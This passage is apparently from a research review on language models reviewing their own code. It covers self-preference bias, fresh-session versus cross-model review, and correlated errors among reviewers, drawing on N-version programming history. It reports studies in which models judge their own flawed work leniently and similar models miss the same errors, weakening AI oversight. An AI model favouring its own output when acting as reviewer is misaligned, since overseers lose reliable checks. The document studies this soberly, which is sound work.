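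Khullar and colleagues measured this with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch is rated higher than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means every working patch was rated above every failing one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

For patches written by GPT-5, AUROC was 0.99 in a new context, 0.92 when the patch was in the previous turn and 0.89 when it was in the same turn. This means that, in a new context, the ratings put a failing patch above a working one in about 1 of every 100 pairs, compared with 8 and 11 in the other two layouts. Most of the decline came from failing patches, whose ratings rose more than those of working patches, so changing the pass mark cannot fully correct it.

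The layout alone did not cause the drop. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same two layouts, as if they were its own, AUROC stayed at 0.99. Across models, the bias in rating code was strongest when the model had actually written the patch. Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognise their own work in some way.

As a result, a developer who tests a self-review prompt on a fixed set of other people's patches may see almost perfect scores, then get noticeably worse reviews when the model checks its own code.

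Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated the security risk of code, and found no consistent change in the bias. This seems to conflict with Tsui's finding that reasoning models have little or no blind spot. The difference may be due to the tasks. A model that reasons at length can redo a sum and find that the results disagree, but it has no similarly quick way to check whether a patch handles every case it should.

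Khullar and colleagues had models rate single patches. They did not test what happens to the bias over a long session, after an agent has tested a fix, revised it and repeatedly described it as correct.

### Telling a model who wrote it

If models go easier on their own work, telling them whose work it is should affect their ratings. Khullar and colleagues tested this in new conversations by describing identical patches as the model's own, as another model's, or not at all. Average ratings of security risk typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. Ratings changed much more when the patch appeared in the model's own turn, even when nothing stated who wrote it.

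Chae and colleagues found that models rated work higher when it was labelled as their own, whether or not the label was true. They had ten models choose sets of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, then rate sets that the prompt described as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". Every ingredient came from the same list, so no set carried the writing style of the model that chose it. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. On a seven-point scale, sets that the judge had really chosen averaged 4.92 when labelled as its own and 4.50 when labelled as another model's. For sets chosen by other models, the averages were 4.91 and 4.48.

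The two findings are closer than they seem, because a gap of about 0.4 on a seven-point scale is only slightly larger, as a share of the scale, than half a point out of ten. Chae and colleagues treat their gap as a bias, while Khullar and colleagues treat theirs as negligible next to the effect of layout. The task may also matter, because a judge can't run tests on a set of story ingredients and has little besides the label to base its rating on.

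Chae and colleagues found no general self-preference when judges saw no labels, after adjusting for the quality of the selections and excluding two judges that gave mostly two neighbouring scores. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found self-preference with and without names, and revealing which model had written each answer reduced the effect by only about 8%. Hiding the author's name is therefore a weak safeguard. Reviewing the work outside the conversation that produced it addresses the larger effect in Khullar and colleagues' experiment.

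### Which part of the human argument applies

Myers's first reason for distrusting programmers as testers of their own code was that they do not really want to find errors. The experiments give little evidence that this is true of a model working alone. Being responsible for a failed investment did not make o4-mini put more money into it, and past spending had almost no effect on gpt-oss-120B. When agents did persist with a failing approach, whose approach it was made no detectable difference. Calling this persistence "sunk-cost bias" is misleading because the term implies an attachment to one's own investment.

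Myers's second reason, that programmers see what they meant to write, has a closer counterpart in models. A model is less likely to challenge a statement in its own turn than the same statement from a user, and it rates its own patches less accurately in the conversation where it wrote them. The cause may not be the lapse of attention that Daneman and Stainton proposed for writers. The remedy is also quicker than the two weeks their students waited, because opening a new conversation immediately removes the model's record of its work. Authorship is also much easier to hide from a model than from a person. Moving the patch into a user's message removes the most obvious sign of who wrote it, though the model may still recognise its own style.

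The third reason was misunderstanding. A model that misunderstands a problem will still misunderstand it when the same text comes from a user, and Tsui's results suggest that this accounts for many errors. Tsui also collected mathematical and factual errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models as if a user had made them. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of these errors, which means they could recognise them but had let them stand in their own work. For the rest, Tsui cannot tell whether the models lacked the knowledge to see the error or had it and again failed to use it.

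## Does a fresh session help, or does it take a different model?

A developer who doubts a model's review of its own code can start a new session with the same model or send the code to a different model. How much each option helps depends on how many errors the model missed because the conversation showed how it wrote the code, and how many it missed because of its training.

### How fresh-session review works

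Song sets out fresh-session review in four steps:

1. The user and the model produce the work in one session, which fills up with instructions, drafts and decisions.
2. The user copies out the finished work and leaves the conversation behind.
3. The user opens a new session, pastes in the work and asks the model to check it for wrong facts, contradictions, problems in real use, passages that a reader could misunderstand, and omissions. For each problem, the model gives the location, the type, the severity and a suggested correction.
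4. The user takes the findings back to the original session, or to another new one, and corrects the work.

In the cache example, the reviewer would receive the edited file and the new test, but not the producer's diagnosis or its statement that "The fix is correct." Song estimates that a review session uses about 5,000 tokens, compared with 50,000 or more for a typical production session. Song expects the shorter input to help because models tend to perform worse as their input grows.

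### One model reviewing in four ways

To test the procedure, Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. The model then planted five errors in each, one for each of the five checks in step 3, 150 in total. One error made a function for counting business days treat Saturdays as working days.

The same model reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews. In a single same-session review, it checked the work in the conversation where it had produced it. In a repeated same-session review, it checked the work a second time in that conversation. In a subagent review, a new session received the work and the user's original request. In a fresh-session review, a new session received only the work. A program then matched the findings to the planted errors by line number,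 shared keywords and type of error.

| Review by Claude Opus 4.6 | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Single same-session review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Subagent with the request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Second same-session review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

Song calculated F1 for each review and then averaged, so the last column does not follow exactly from the other two.

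A review in a fresh session and a single review in the session that produced the work each found about 1.4 of the five errors per piece. The fresh session raised fewer false alarms (3.1 per piece, compared with 4.2), which accounts for its slightly higher F1 score.

Song first reported that fresh-session review beat all three alternatives, but later corrected the paper. The original statistical tests had used only the first of the three runs. In that run, the fresh session scored 37.2%, well ahead of the others. It scored 25.0% and 23.7% in the next two runs and did not come first in either.

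The other problem is that, for one of the three runs of single same-session review, 92% of the descriptions of findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song could not confirm that they were a model's unedited output and excluded the run. It had scored 19.4%, lower than the other two, so excluding it raised the average for single same-session review. Fresh-session review beats all three alternatives when the run is included, but without it, only the advantage over a second same-session review is statistically significant (p = .004). The advantage over a single same-session review is not (p = .26). The remaining records from Claude's reviews can't be checked either, because they lack the raw output.

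Even the surviving result may not be due to the conversation history alone. The prompt that Song specified for the second look asked the model to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned before, which encourages new findings whether or not any errors are left. The fresh session had no such instruction. In the first run, 20 of the 30 fresh sessions also answered in English, while most of the other reviews were in Korean. The matching program compared the reviews' keywords with Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have undercounted what the fresh sessions found. The result is still a reason to take a second look in a new session, but it is weak evidence about why the new session does better.

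The comparison with a single same-session review may also understate the benefit of a fresh session. Song's specified prompts gave the same-session reviewer the work in a user's message. In Khullar and colleagues' experiment, models rated patches less accurately when the patch appeared in their own turn, so Song's set-up removed one of the main disadvantages of same-session review. The pieces were also short and came from fixed prompts. An agent that has spent hours on a leak, and has announced several times that it found the cause, has much more earlier context when it reviews its work.

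Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, extended the fresh session by letting the reviewer question the producer, read the answers and review again. Recall rose by 8 percentage points, but false alarms rose by 62%, and F1 fell from 37.6% for a single pass to 30.3%. Repeating the review without the questions and answers lowered F1 further, to 26.3%. The paper predates the correction, and Song chose not to rely on its conclusions in later work.

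Song drafted the first paper with a model and put the draft through fresh-session review. One session found 15 errors, including figures in the summary that disagreed with the tables. A later session, which concentrated on the references, found wrong or invented author names in 7 of the 15 entries; the earlier reviewer had missed all of them. The first public version still credited Tsui with figures that do not appear in Tsui's paper, and wrongly stated that the ranking of the four conditions held in all three runs. A reviewer can notice that two numbers disagree using only the draft, but has to open the cited paper or the results to catch a false citation or a misreported ranking.

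### Bringing in other models

In October 2026 Song extended the experiment to three outside reviewers: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They reviewed the same 30 pieces, with and without the original request. Their reviews without the request are the most comparable to those from a fresh session of Claude, because the specified prompt was identical.

| Reviewer, given only the work | Recall | Precision | F1 |
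|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |

GPT-5.4 did slightly better when it also saw the request, at 32.3%, the highest score in the experiment. The difference from Claude's 28.6% was not statistically significant, but with only 30 pieces of work, this does not show that the two are equally good, and Song does not claim it does.

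GPT-5.4 found about 40% of the planted errors and Claude 27%, but GPT-5.4 also raised more false alarms. F1 scores don't show this difference, which could matter in practice. For the cache, where missing an error is far worse than raising a false alarm, GPT-5.4's tradeoff would be better.

The scores also varied with the kind of work. On code, a fresh session of Claude scored 40.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 29.8% with the same prompt. On tutorials, Claude scored 24.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 40.7%, and every outside model scored higher than every form of review by Claude, with or without the request. Song suggests that the model that wrote the code understands its patterns better, while documents benefit from a reader with different expectations. That explanation is a guess, and the pattern itself may not recur, since each category had only ten pieces and there was no statistical test.

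A developer can also use both kinds of reviewer. In the first run, Claude's fresh sessions found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of these errors, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two fresh sessions of Claude found 64 (42.7%), which is 14 percentage points fewer for the same number of reviews, a statistically significant difference (p = .006). Two reviews in the same Claude session found only 53.

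But GPT-5.4 alone had found 64 errors, as many as two Claude sessions combined, so the mixed pair might have won simply because GPT-5.4 was better at finding errors. Song therefore compared the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4, leaving out one piece of work on which a review had failed. The mixed pair found 82 of the remaining 145 errors, and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. That 4-point difference could easily be due to chance (margin of error −2 to +10). Most of the 14-point gain may therefore have come from using a better reviewer rather than from pairing different models.

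The headline figures also come from a run in which Claude did well. Its fresh sessions found 56 errors in the first run, 37 in the second and 29 in the third. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude sessions found 30.0% to 42.7%. Mixed pairs still look better, but these figures recombine the same reviews and are not new evidence.

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports that combining Claude Haiku 4.5's findings with those of one other model lowered F1 on 150 code samples. The two models mostly found the same bugs, and the second model added its own false alarms. In 19 of the samples, none of the five models in the study found anything.

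A different model also has its own gaps in knowledge. Song sorted the outside models' 1,995 false alarms by keyword and attributed 187 of them to what the reviewer had or had not learned in training. In 136 of those, the reviewer said that a tool or feature specific to the producer did not exist. Nobody checked the sorting by hand, but the mistake is a natural one for a reviewer whose training ended before a tool came out or whose developer does not make it.

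### A better reviewer or only a different one?

Each outside model in Song's experiment differed from Claude in at least two ways, its training and its ability to find errors. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were both outside models, but one scored higher than Claude and the other lower. Because the experiment had only one model at each level of ability, it cannot separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a more capable one.

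GPT-5.4 also ran in a different environment, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which can open files in the folder it works in. Song has no record of which folder that was, so GPT-5.4 may have had access to the list of planted errors, although none of its findings mentions the list.

Swapping the models' roles is one way to test whether a review helps because of the reviewer's ability or because the reviewer is a different model. If GPT-5.4 wrote the work and Claude reviewed it, any benefit from using a different model should remain, while any benefit from GPT-5.4's ability as a reviewer should disappear. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found that a second model's review helped one of two writing models and hurt the other, so it does matter which model writes and which reviews.

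Reviewers also differ in how readily they object. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, examined a review tool that will not run if the producer and reviewer are known to come from the same developer. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python functions, and hidden tests sorted them into faulty and correct ones. All the faulty functions had passed the tests visible to the model, so they were the harder cases. Dong switched off the tool's rule and compared two models as reviewers: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from the same developer as Haiku. Each read every function eight times, and a function counted as rejected if any reading reported a fault serious enough to block it.

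| | Faulty functions | Correct functions |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected by GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Rejected by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Any finding by GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.5% | 19.3% |
| Any finding by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.1% | 34.0% |

The outside model appears to do much better in the top half of the table, but the order reverses in the bottom half, which counts every finding, however minor. Claude Sonnet 4.6 objected to more of the faulty functions but rated few of its objections as serious. When all findings are counted, each model flagged faulty functions about 1.7 to 1.8 times as often as correct ones, so neither was clearly better at telling them apart.

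Some of the gap in the top half also comes from how the models ran. The tool set Claude Sonnet 4.6 to give nearly the same answer every time, so reading the code eight times added little. GPT-5.6 Terra's answers varied, so its rejections added up over the eight readings. The gap was 10 percentage points after one reading and 26 after eight. Dong concludes that the 26 points do not measure reviewing ability. They do not measure independence either, because the experiment did not compare the two reviewers at the same rate of false alarms.

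### When every model checks every other

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) came closer to separating the effect of using a different model from the effect of the model's ability. They had 37 models from seven families solve nine sets of problems, including mathematics, Sudoku and general knowledge, and judge their own and one another's answers. The judging model, or verifier, saw the problem and an answer and decided whether the answer was correct. In *self-verification*, a model judges its own answers. In *intra-family verification*, it judges answers from other models in its family, such as a smaller version of itself. In *cross-family verification*, it judges answers from models in other families.

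Lu and colleagues measured the benefit as *verifier gain*:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

They call the first term precision. It is the precision of acceptances, whereas precision in Song's tables refers to reported errors.

Suppose a model answers 100 problems and gets 60 right. A verifier accepts 50 of the right answers and 20 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 70 accepted answers, 50 are right, or 71%, so the gain is 11 percentage points. A more lenient verifier accepts the same 50 right answers but 32 of the wrong ones. Now 50 of 82 accepted answers are right, or 61%, so the gain is only 1 point even though the verifier rejected 8 wrong answers.

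The measure estimates how much results would improve if the first model kept producing new answers until the verifier accepted one. Lu and colleagues tried this with 144 pairs of models and up to ten attempts per problem. The real improvements tracked the estimates, more closely as the number of attempts increased.

Self-verification produced the smallest gains and cross-family verification the largest. More capable models were better judges overall, but more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and from models in their own family. In the two Qwen families that Lu and colleagues compared before and after training in reasoning, gains from self-verification fell after the training and gains from cross-family verification rose.

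One possible reason is that reasoning models already check their work while they produce it. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. A further check by the same model then has to find errors that its first check missed.

Even across model families, the verifier accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike, and the gain from cross-family verification was smaller. Lu and colleagues measured this similarity by converting each solution into a list of numbers that represents its content, then comparing the two models' lists on the same problems.

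They interpret this as a bias toward reasoning that resembles the verifier's own. It could also happen without any bias, because a verifier often checks an answer by working through the problem. A model that reasons like the solver will tend to make the same mistake, reach the same wrong answer and judge it correct.

Differences between model families explain only part of the advantage of cross-family verification, though. When a strong model judges other families, many of the answers come from weaker models. Those answers contain more errors, and probably more obvious ones, so filtering them helps more. When that model judges its own answers, most are already right and the remaining errors are hard to spot. A fair test has to account for how convincing each model's errors are.

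How much a verifier helps also depends on the type of problem. Gains were larger in mathematics and logic puzzles such as Sudoku, where checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Gains were smaller for questions of fact, where the verifier needs much the same knowledge as the model that answered.

### A model's own errors, unsigned

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that allowance in *Verification Mirage*. They had six models that accept both images and text answer questions about medical images from five collections. They then gathered 20,394 wrong answers and had every model judge each one in a new session, without revealing which model had written it, for a total of 122,364 judgments. Since all the answers were wrong, every acceptance was a false acceptance.

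Their statistical analysis estimated how lenient each verifier was in general and how readily other verifiers accepted each model's errors. All six verifiers were more lenient toward their own errors than those two factors would predict. Depending on the model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. At those ratios, a verifier that accepted half of comparable errors from other models would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

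Jin and colleagues tested whether models favour their own answers regardless of correctness by having the six models judge 1,200 answers, half of them correct. The models favoured their own answers in both cases, but on average the preference was 7 percentage points stronger for wrong answers. The estimated difference for individual models ranged from −7 to +26 points, so the average may not describe any particular model well.

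Another test shows more directly why a new session was not enough. Jin and colleagues hid answers they knew were wrong and had the same models answer the questions again in a new session. In 79% of cases, the new answer repeated the old error or was compatible with it. In a stricter follow-up with 1,503 wrong answers, only 8% of the new answers were correct. The new sessions contained no earlier answer for the models to defend or be influenced by, so the models produced the error again from the image and the question.

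The same model can still do better when given a narrower question. Jin and colleagues designed MirageCheck to recheck answers that a model has already accepted. The model first answers the question again without seeing its earlier answer. It then turns the difference between the two answers into a specific question about the image, such as which side a finding is on. A new session answers that question without seeing either answer, and a last step decides which answer the observation supports. On the PathVQA collection, this reduced false acceptance from 74% to 32%. Some of that reduction came from rejecting more answers overall, including right ones. The average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected rose only from 53% to 62%, where guessing would score 50%.

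These were small open models looking at medical images, an especially difficult case. False acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on everyday ones. A code reviewer can also run the program to see what it does, a form of evidence the models in this study lacked.

A model that is lenient toward its own error does not seem to resist having it corrected. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026), models accepted about 80% to 85% of the corrections to their own drafts that a program had verified, roughly the same share as models that had not written the drafts. As in Tyen and colleagues' study, the weakness of self-review seems to be in finding the fault, so once a reviewer or a test has found it, the original model may be as suitable as any other to judge the correction.

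### What a fresh session removes and what it leaves

A fresh session removes anything the model picked up from the original conversation, such as the mistaken diagnosis in the cache example, and the code no longer appears in the model's own turn. The user doesn't need a second supplier, and the review can cost less than continuing a long session. Song's results don't give good reason to expect a fresh session to find more errors than a first same-session review of short work, but they do favour it over a second review in the same session.

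A fresh session does not remove errors the model would make again from the same starting point, such as assuming that user numbers are unique. The repeated errors in Jin and colleagues' experiment are the clearest evidence of this, and more sessions of the same model would mostly have repeated them.

A different model might not make that assumption. It might also know something the producer didn't, or solve the problem in a way that makes the error easier to notice. The evidence for this is reasonably good for small open models judging answers to set problems, but more limited for current models reviewing code. A different model can also find fewer errors than a fresh session of the same one. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 were both different models from the producer, but Gemini found fewer errors than a fresh session of Claude. A developer choosing an outside reviewer should therefore look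 first for models that are good at finding errors in that kind of work, and then choose one whose solutions differ from the producer's.

Some errors will escape both a fresh session and a different model because neither has the information needed to recognise them. Dong examined 57 faulty functions that three models had all passed in repeated readings. Two models judged that for 44 of them, the specification did not settle what the function should do in the failing case. The exact number is uncertain because no person rated the functions, one of the two judges had helped design the study, and the other was among the three models that had passed the functions. But if a specification doesn't state whether two tenants can each have a user 7, a model from another company has no more information than a new session of the model that wrote the code.

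## How much can a second reviewer add when errors are shared?

A second reviewer can help only by catching errors that the first one missed. If both tend to miss the same ones, two capable reviewers may together find few more errors than one. Reviewers have *correlated errors* when they make mistakes on the same items more often than chance would predict. The resulting loss in detection can be calculated from how often each reviewer misses an error and how often both miss the same one.

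### The chance that both miss an error

Let A equal 1 when the first reviewer misses an error and 0 when that reviewer finds it, and let B do the same for the second reviewer. The average of A over all the errors is the first reviewer's miss rate, a, and the average of B is the second reviewer's, b. The product A × B equals 1 only when both miss, so its average is the share of errors that both miss. The covariance of A and B is defined as that average minus a × b. Rearranging gives:

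P(both miss) = a × b + covariance

If one reviewer's misses have nothing to do with the other's, the covariance is zero, and two reviewers who each miss half the errors will both miss a quarter. A positive covariance adds to that quarter. Because the size of a covariance depends on the miss rates, researchers usually convert it to a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1:

correlation = covariance ÷ √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

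In the first run of Song's experiment, a fresh session of Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors. Claude therefore missed 94 (62.7%) and GPT-5.4 missed 86 (57.3%). If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.627 × 0.573 = 35.9% of the errors, and at least one of them would find the other 96. Together they found only 85, and both missed the remaining 65 (43.3%). The covariance of their misses is 0.433 − 0.359 = 0.074, and the correlation is about 0.31.

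GPT-5.4 found 43% of all the errors but only 31% of those that Claude had missed (29 of 94). Adding its findings to Claude's still increased the number of errors found by half. Some of the correlation may also come from Song's scoring program. If the record of an error was badly worded, the program could have counted that error as missed by both reviewers when one had found it.

Song also measured how much the errors found in different reviews overlapped. Two fresh Claude sessions shared on average 52% of the errors that either found. The figure was 46% for Claude and GPT-5.4, and 37% for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash, although overlap also falls when one reviewer finds few errors, as Gemini did. A fresh session and a same-session review by Claude shared 60%, more than two fresh sessions did, so clearing the conversation did not noticeably change which errors Claude found.

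### Why reviewers who never confer miss the same errors

The theory behind this comes from engineers who wanted reliable software for aircraft and other dangerous machinery. In *N-version programming*, several programmers separately write their own versions of the same program, and the system follows the majority of the outputs. The method assumes that people who work apart will make different mistakes.

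Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that working apart is not enough. For each input x, they defined θ(x) as the share of programmers whose version would fail on it. The chance that two randomly chosen versions both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

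The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the programmers work separately. The same reasoning applies to review if θ is the share of reviewers who would miss a given error. An error that one reviewer missed is more likely to be hard to see, so the next reviewer is more likely to miss it too.

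Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the versions to come from different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The covariance between the two patterns then replaces the variance. If what is hard for one method is easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the two versions fail together less often than independent versions would.

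Suppose half of the errors in some code are easy to see by reading it and half are hard to see that way, while the reverse is true for someone who runs the program and watches what it does:

| | Easy to see by reading | Hard to see by reading | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader misses | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Two readers both miss | 4% | 64% | 34% |
| One tester misses | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| A reader and a tester both miss | 16% | 16% | 16% |

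Each person in this example misses half the errors, so any pair would miss 25% if their misses were independent. Two readers miss more than that, and a reader paired with a tester misses less, although the tester alone finds no more errors than the second reader.

A second person reading the faulty cache's key may also wrongly believe that no two tenants have a user 7. A tester with the same false belief could still expose the leak by creating two tenants, letting the service number their users automatically, and checking whether either tenant receives the other's data.

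*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* notes that Eckhardt and Lee's result is the worst case, even when the covariance is positive. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and for two methods with the same average and spread of difficulty, that product is the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. Choosing a different but equally good method therefore can't make the result worse on average, though choosing one that misses more errors can.

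Popov and Strigini (1998) point out in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems* that both models give the average behaviour to expect from a randomly chosen pair of versions, whereas an engineer has to rely on one specific pair. A team with two reviewers also has to rely on a specific pair.

It is less clear whether a different prompt counts as a different method for a language model. In a small security audit of two code libraries, Song asked three models to review as an attacker, a defender and an architect. One model's findings under two roles overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 15% for two models in the same role. Nobody checked whether the findings were real vulnerabilities, so some of the difference may come from false alarms.

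### The third and fourth reviewer

Each further reviewer works on errors that have already escaped everyone else, so the remaining ones are harder on average. Nicola and Goyal (1990), in *Modeling of correlated failures and community error recovery in multiversion software*, proposed the beta-binomial distribution for such problems. It assumes that difficulty varies from item to item along a smooth curve, whose spread determines the correlation. If every reviewer finds a share f of the errors and every pair has correlation r, the chance that a new reviewer finds an error that n others have missed is:

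f × (1 − r) ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Claude and GPT-5.4 found 60 of 150 errors on average, so f is 0.4, and r is 0.31. For a panel of equally good reviewers, the formula gives:

| Reviewers | Errors found if independent | Errors found at correlation 0.31 | Chance that the newest reviewer finds an error the others missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 40% |
| 2 | 96 | 85 | 28% |
| 3 | 118 | 99 | 21% |
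| 4 | 131 | 107 | 17% |

Each additional reviewer finds fewer new errors than the last, even if reviewers miss errors independently, because fewer are left to find. The number falls faster when their misses are correlated. Four reviewers at this correlation find fewer errors than three independent ones would. Each reviewer also adds false alarms, and if those overlap less than the real findings do, precision falls as the panel grows.

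The one real example is more discouraging. When Song added Gemini 2.5 Pro's findings to those of Claude and GPT-5.4, the number of errors found rose only from 85 to 87. Gemini's average recall was 29%, so an independent reviewer with the same recall would have found about 19 of the 65 remaining errors.

The formula can mislead partly because correlations between pairs of reviewers do not determine how often all three miss the same error. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of error. Reviewer A misses kinds 1 and 2, and reviewer B misses kinds 1 and 3. If reviewer C misses kinds 2 and 3, every pair has a correlation of zero and no error escapes all three. If C instead misses kinds 1 and 4, the correlations are still zero, but a quarter of the errors escape all three.

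*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all the models it compared were wrong on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, so no way of choosing among their answers could exceed 94.8% accuracy. On each of 130 difficult science questions, by contrast, at least one of 52 models was right. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations between the models' errors underestimated the 5.2% figure for mathematics by a factor of about 2.5. A team that wants to know how often all its reviewers miss the same error therefore has to count those cases directly.

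### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known test of independence, reported in Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), used human programmers. Twenty-seven students at universities in Virginia and California each wrote the same program without discussing it. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

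Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. Given their individual failure rates, if the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. One version from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. By chance, those two would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

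About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but failed in borderline cases because the computer rounded the numbers. Others overlooked one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. The specification caused neither fault. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group also shared several faults with other programs.

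Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of the problem were harder for everyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. They also suggested that compilers and tests may remove the faults peculiar to one programmer and leave those that programmers share. If so, a producer who has already checked the work may similarly have removed the easy errors, leaving the reviewer with those that most people miss.

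The experiment drew years of criticism, mainly from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students. They objected that the problem was small, that students had written the programs without a prescribed development method, and that the testing was inadequate. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and cited their own six-version experiment, in which identical faults were rare.

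Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed on average on 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though they conceded that the UCLA inputs may have been unusually hard. The six-version experiment counted identical faults but did not test whether the programs failed independently. Different faults can still make programs fail on the same input, as they often did among Knight and Leveson's 27 versions.

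The strongest part of the reply was a second experiment, which Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) published as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. It used 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to UCLA's. These programs did not fail independently either, and one of the critics, John Kelly, co-authored the paper. The objection about size still stands, because Knight and Leveson's programs averaged only 554 lines. They themselves limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied.

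Using three versions still made failures much rarer, even though their errors were correlated. Knight and Leveson reported that when three versions voted, the average failure rate fell from about 700 per million inputs to 40. If the versions had failed independently, the expected rate would have been about 1 per million. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have greatly underestimated the remaining risk.

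### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with the idea again. But models from different companies may have trained on much of the same text, whereas programmers at two universities at least learned their trade separately.

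Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so their overall agreement is a poor measure of shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly, and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. On a leaderboard of 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

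Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models built on the same architecture. Agreement was also higher between more accurate models, even after allowing for whether they came from the same company. Using models from different companies does not guarantee that they will make different errors. A model sold by Google and one sold by Writer chose the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

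The 60% measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It isn't a correlation and doesn't measure how often both are wrong, so it can't go into the formula for joint misses. Agreeing more often than random choice would predict is also weak evidence that two models are alike. Question writers often include a wrong option meant to tempt people, and two models could both choose it without having anything else in common.

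Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for accuracy in a different way. They subtracted the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, they would both be right on 81% of questions and give the same wrong answer on another 0.3%. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.813) ÷ (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives each option, so two models that narrowly favour different answers aren't counted as fully disagreeing.

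By this measure, more capable models made more similar mistakes. Models used as judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the smaller Qwen 41%.

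Two better models can miss fewer errors together even when their errors are more correlated. If two models each miss 50% of errors with a correlation of 0.2, 30% of errors get past both. If their successors each miss 20% with a correlation of 0.5, only 12% get past both. But the second reviewer adds less in the newer pair, catching a further 8% of all errors rather than 20%. In both pairs it catches 40% of what the first reviewer missed, even though each newer model catches 80% of errors when it works alone and each older model catches 50%.

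### Accuracy or independence?

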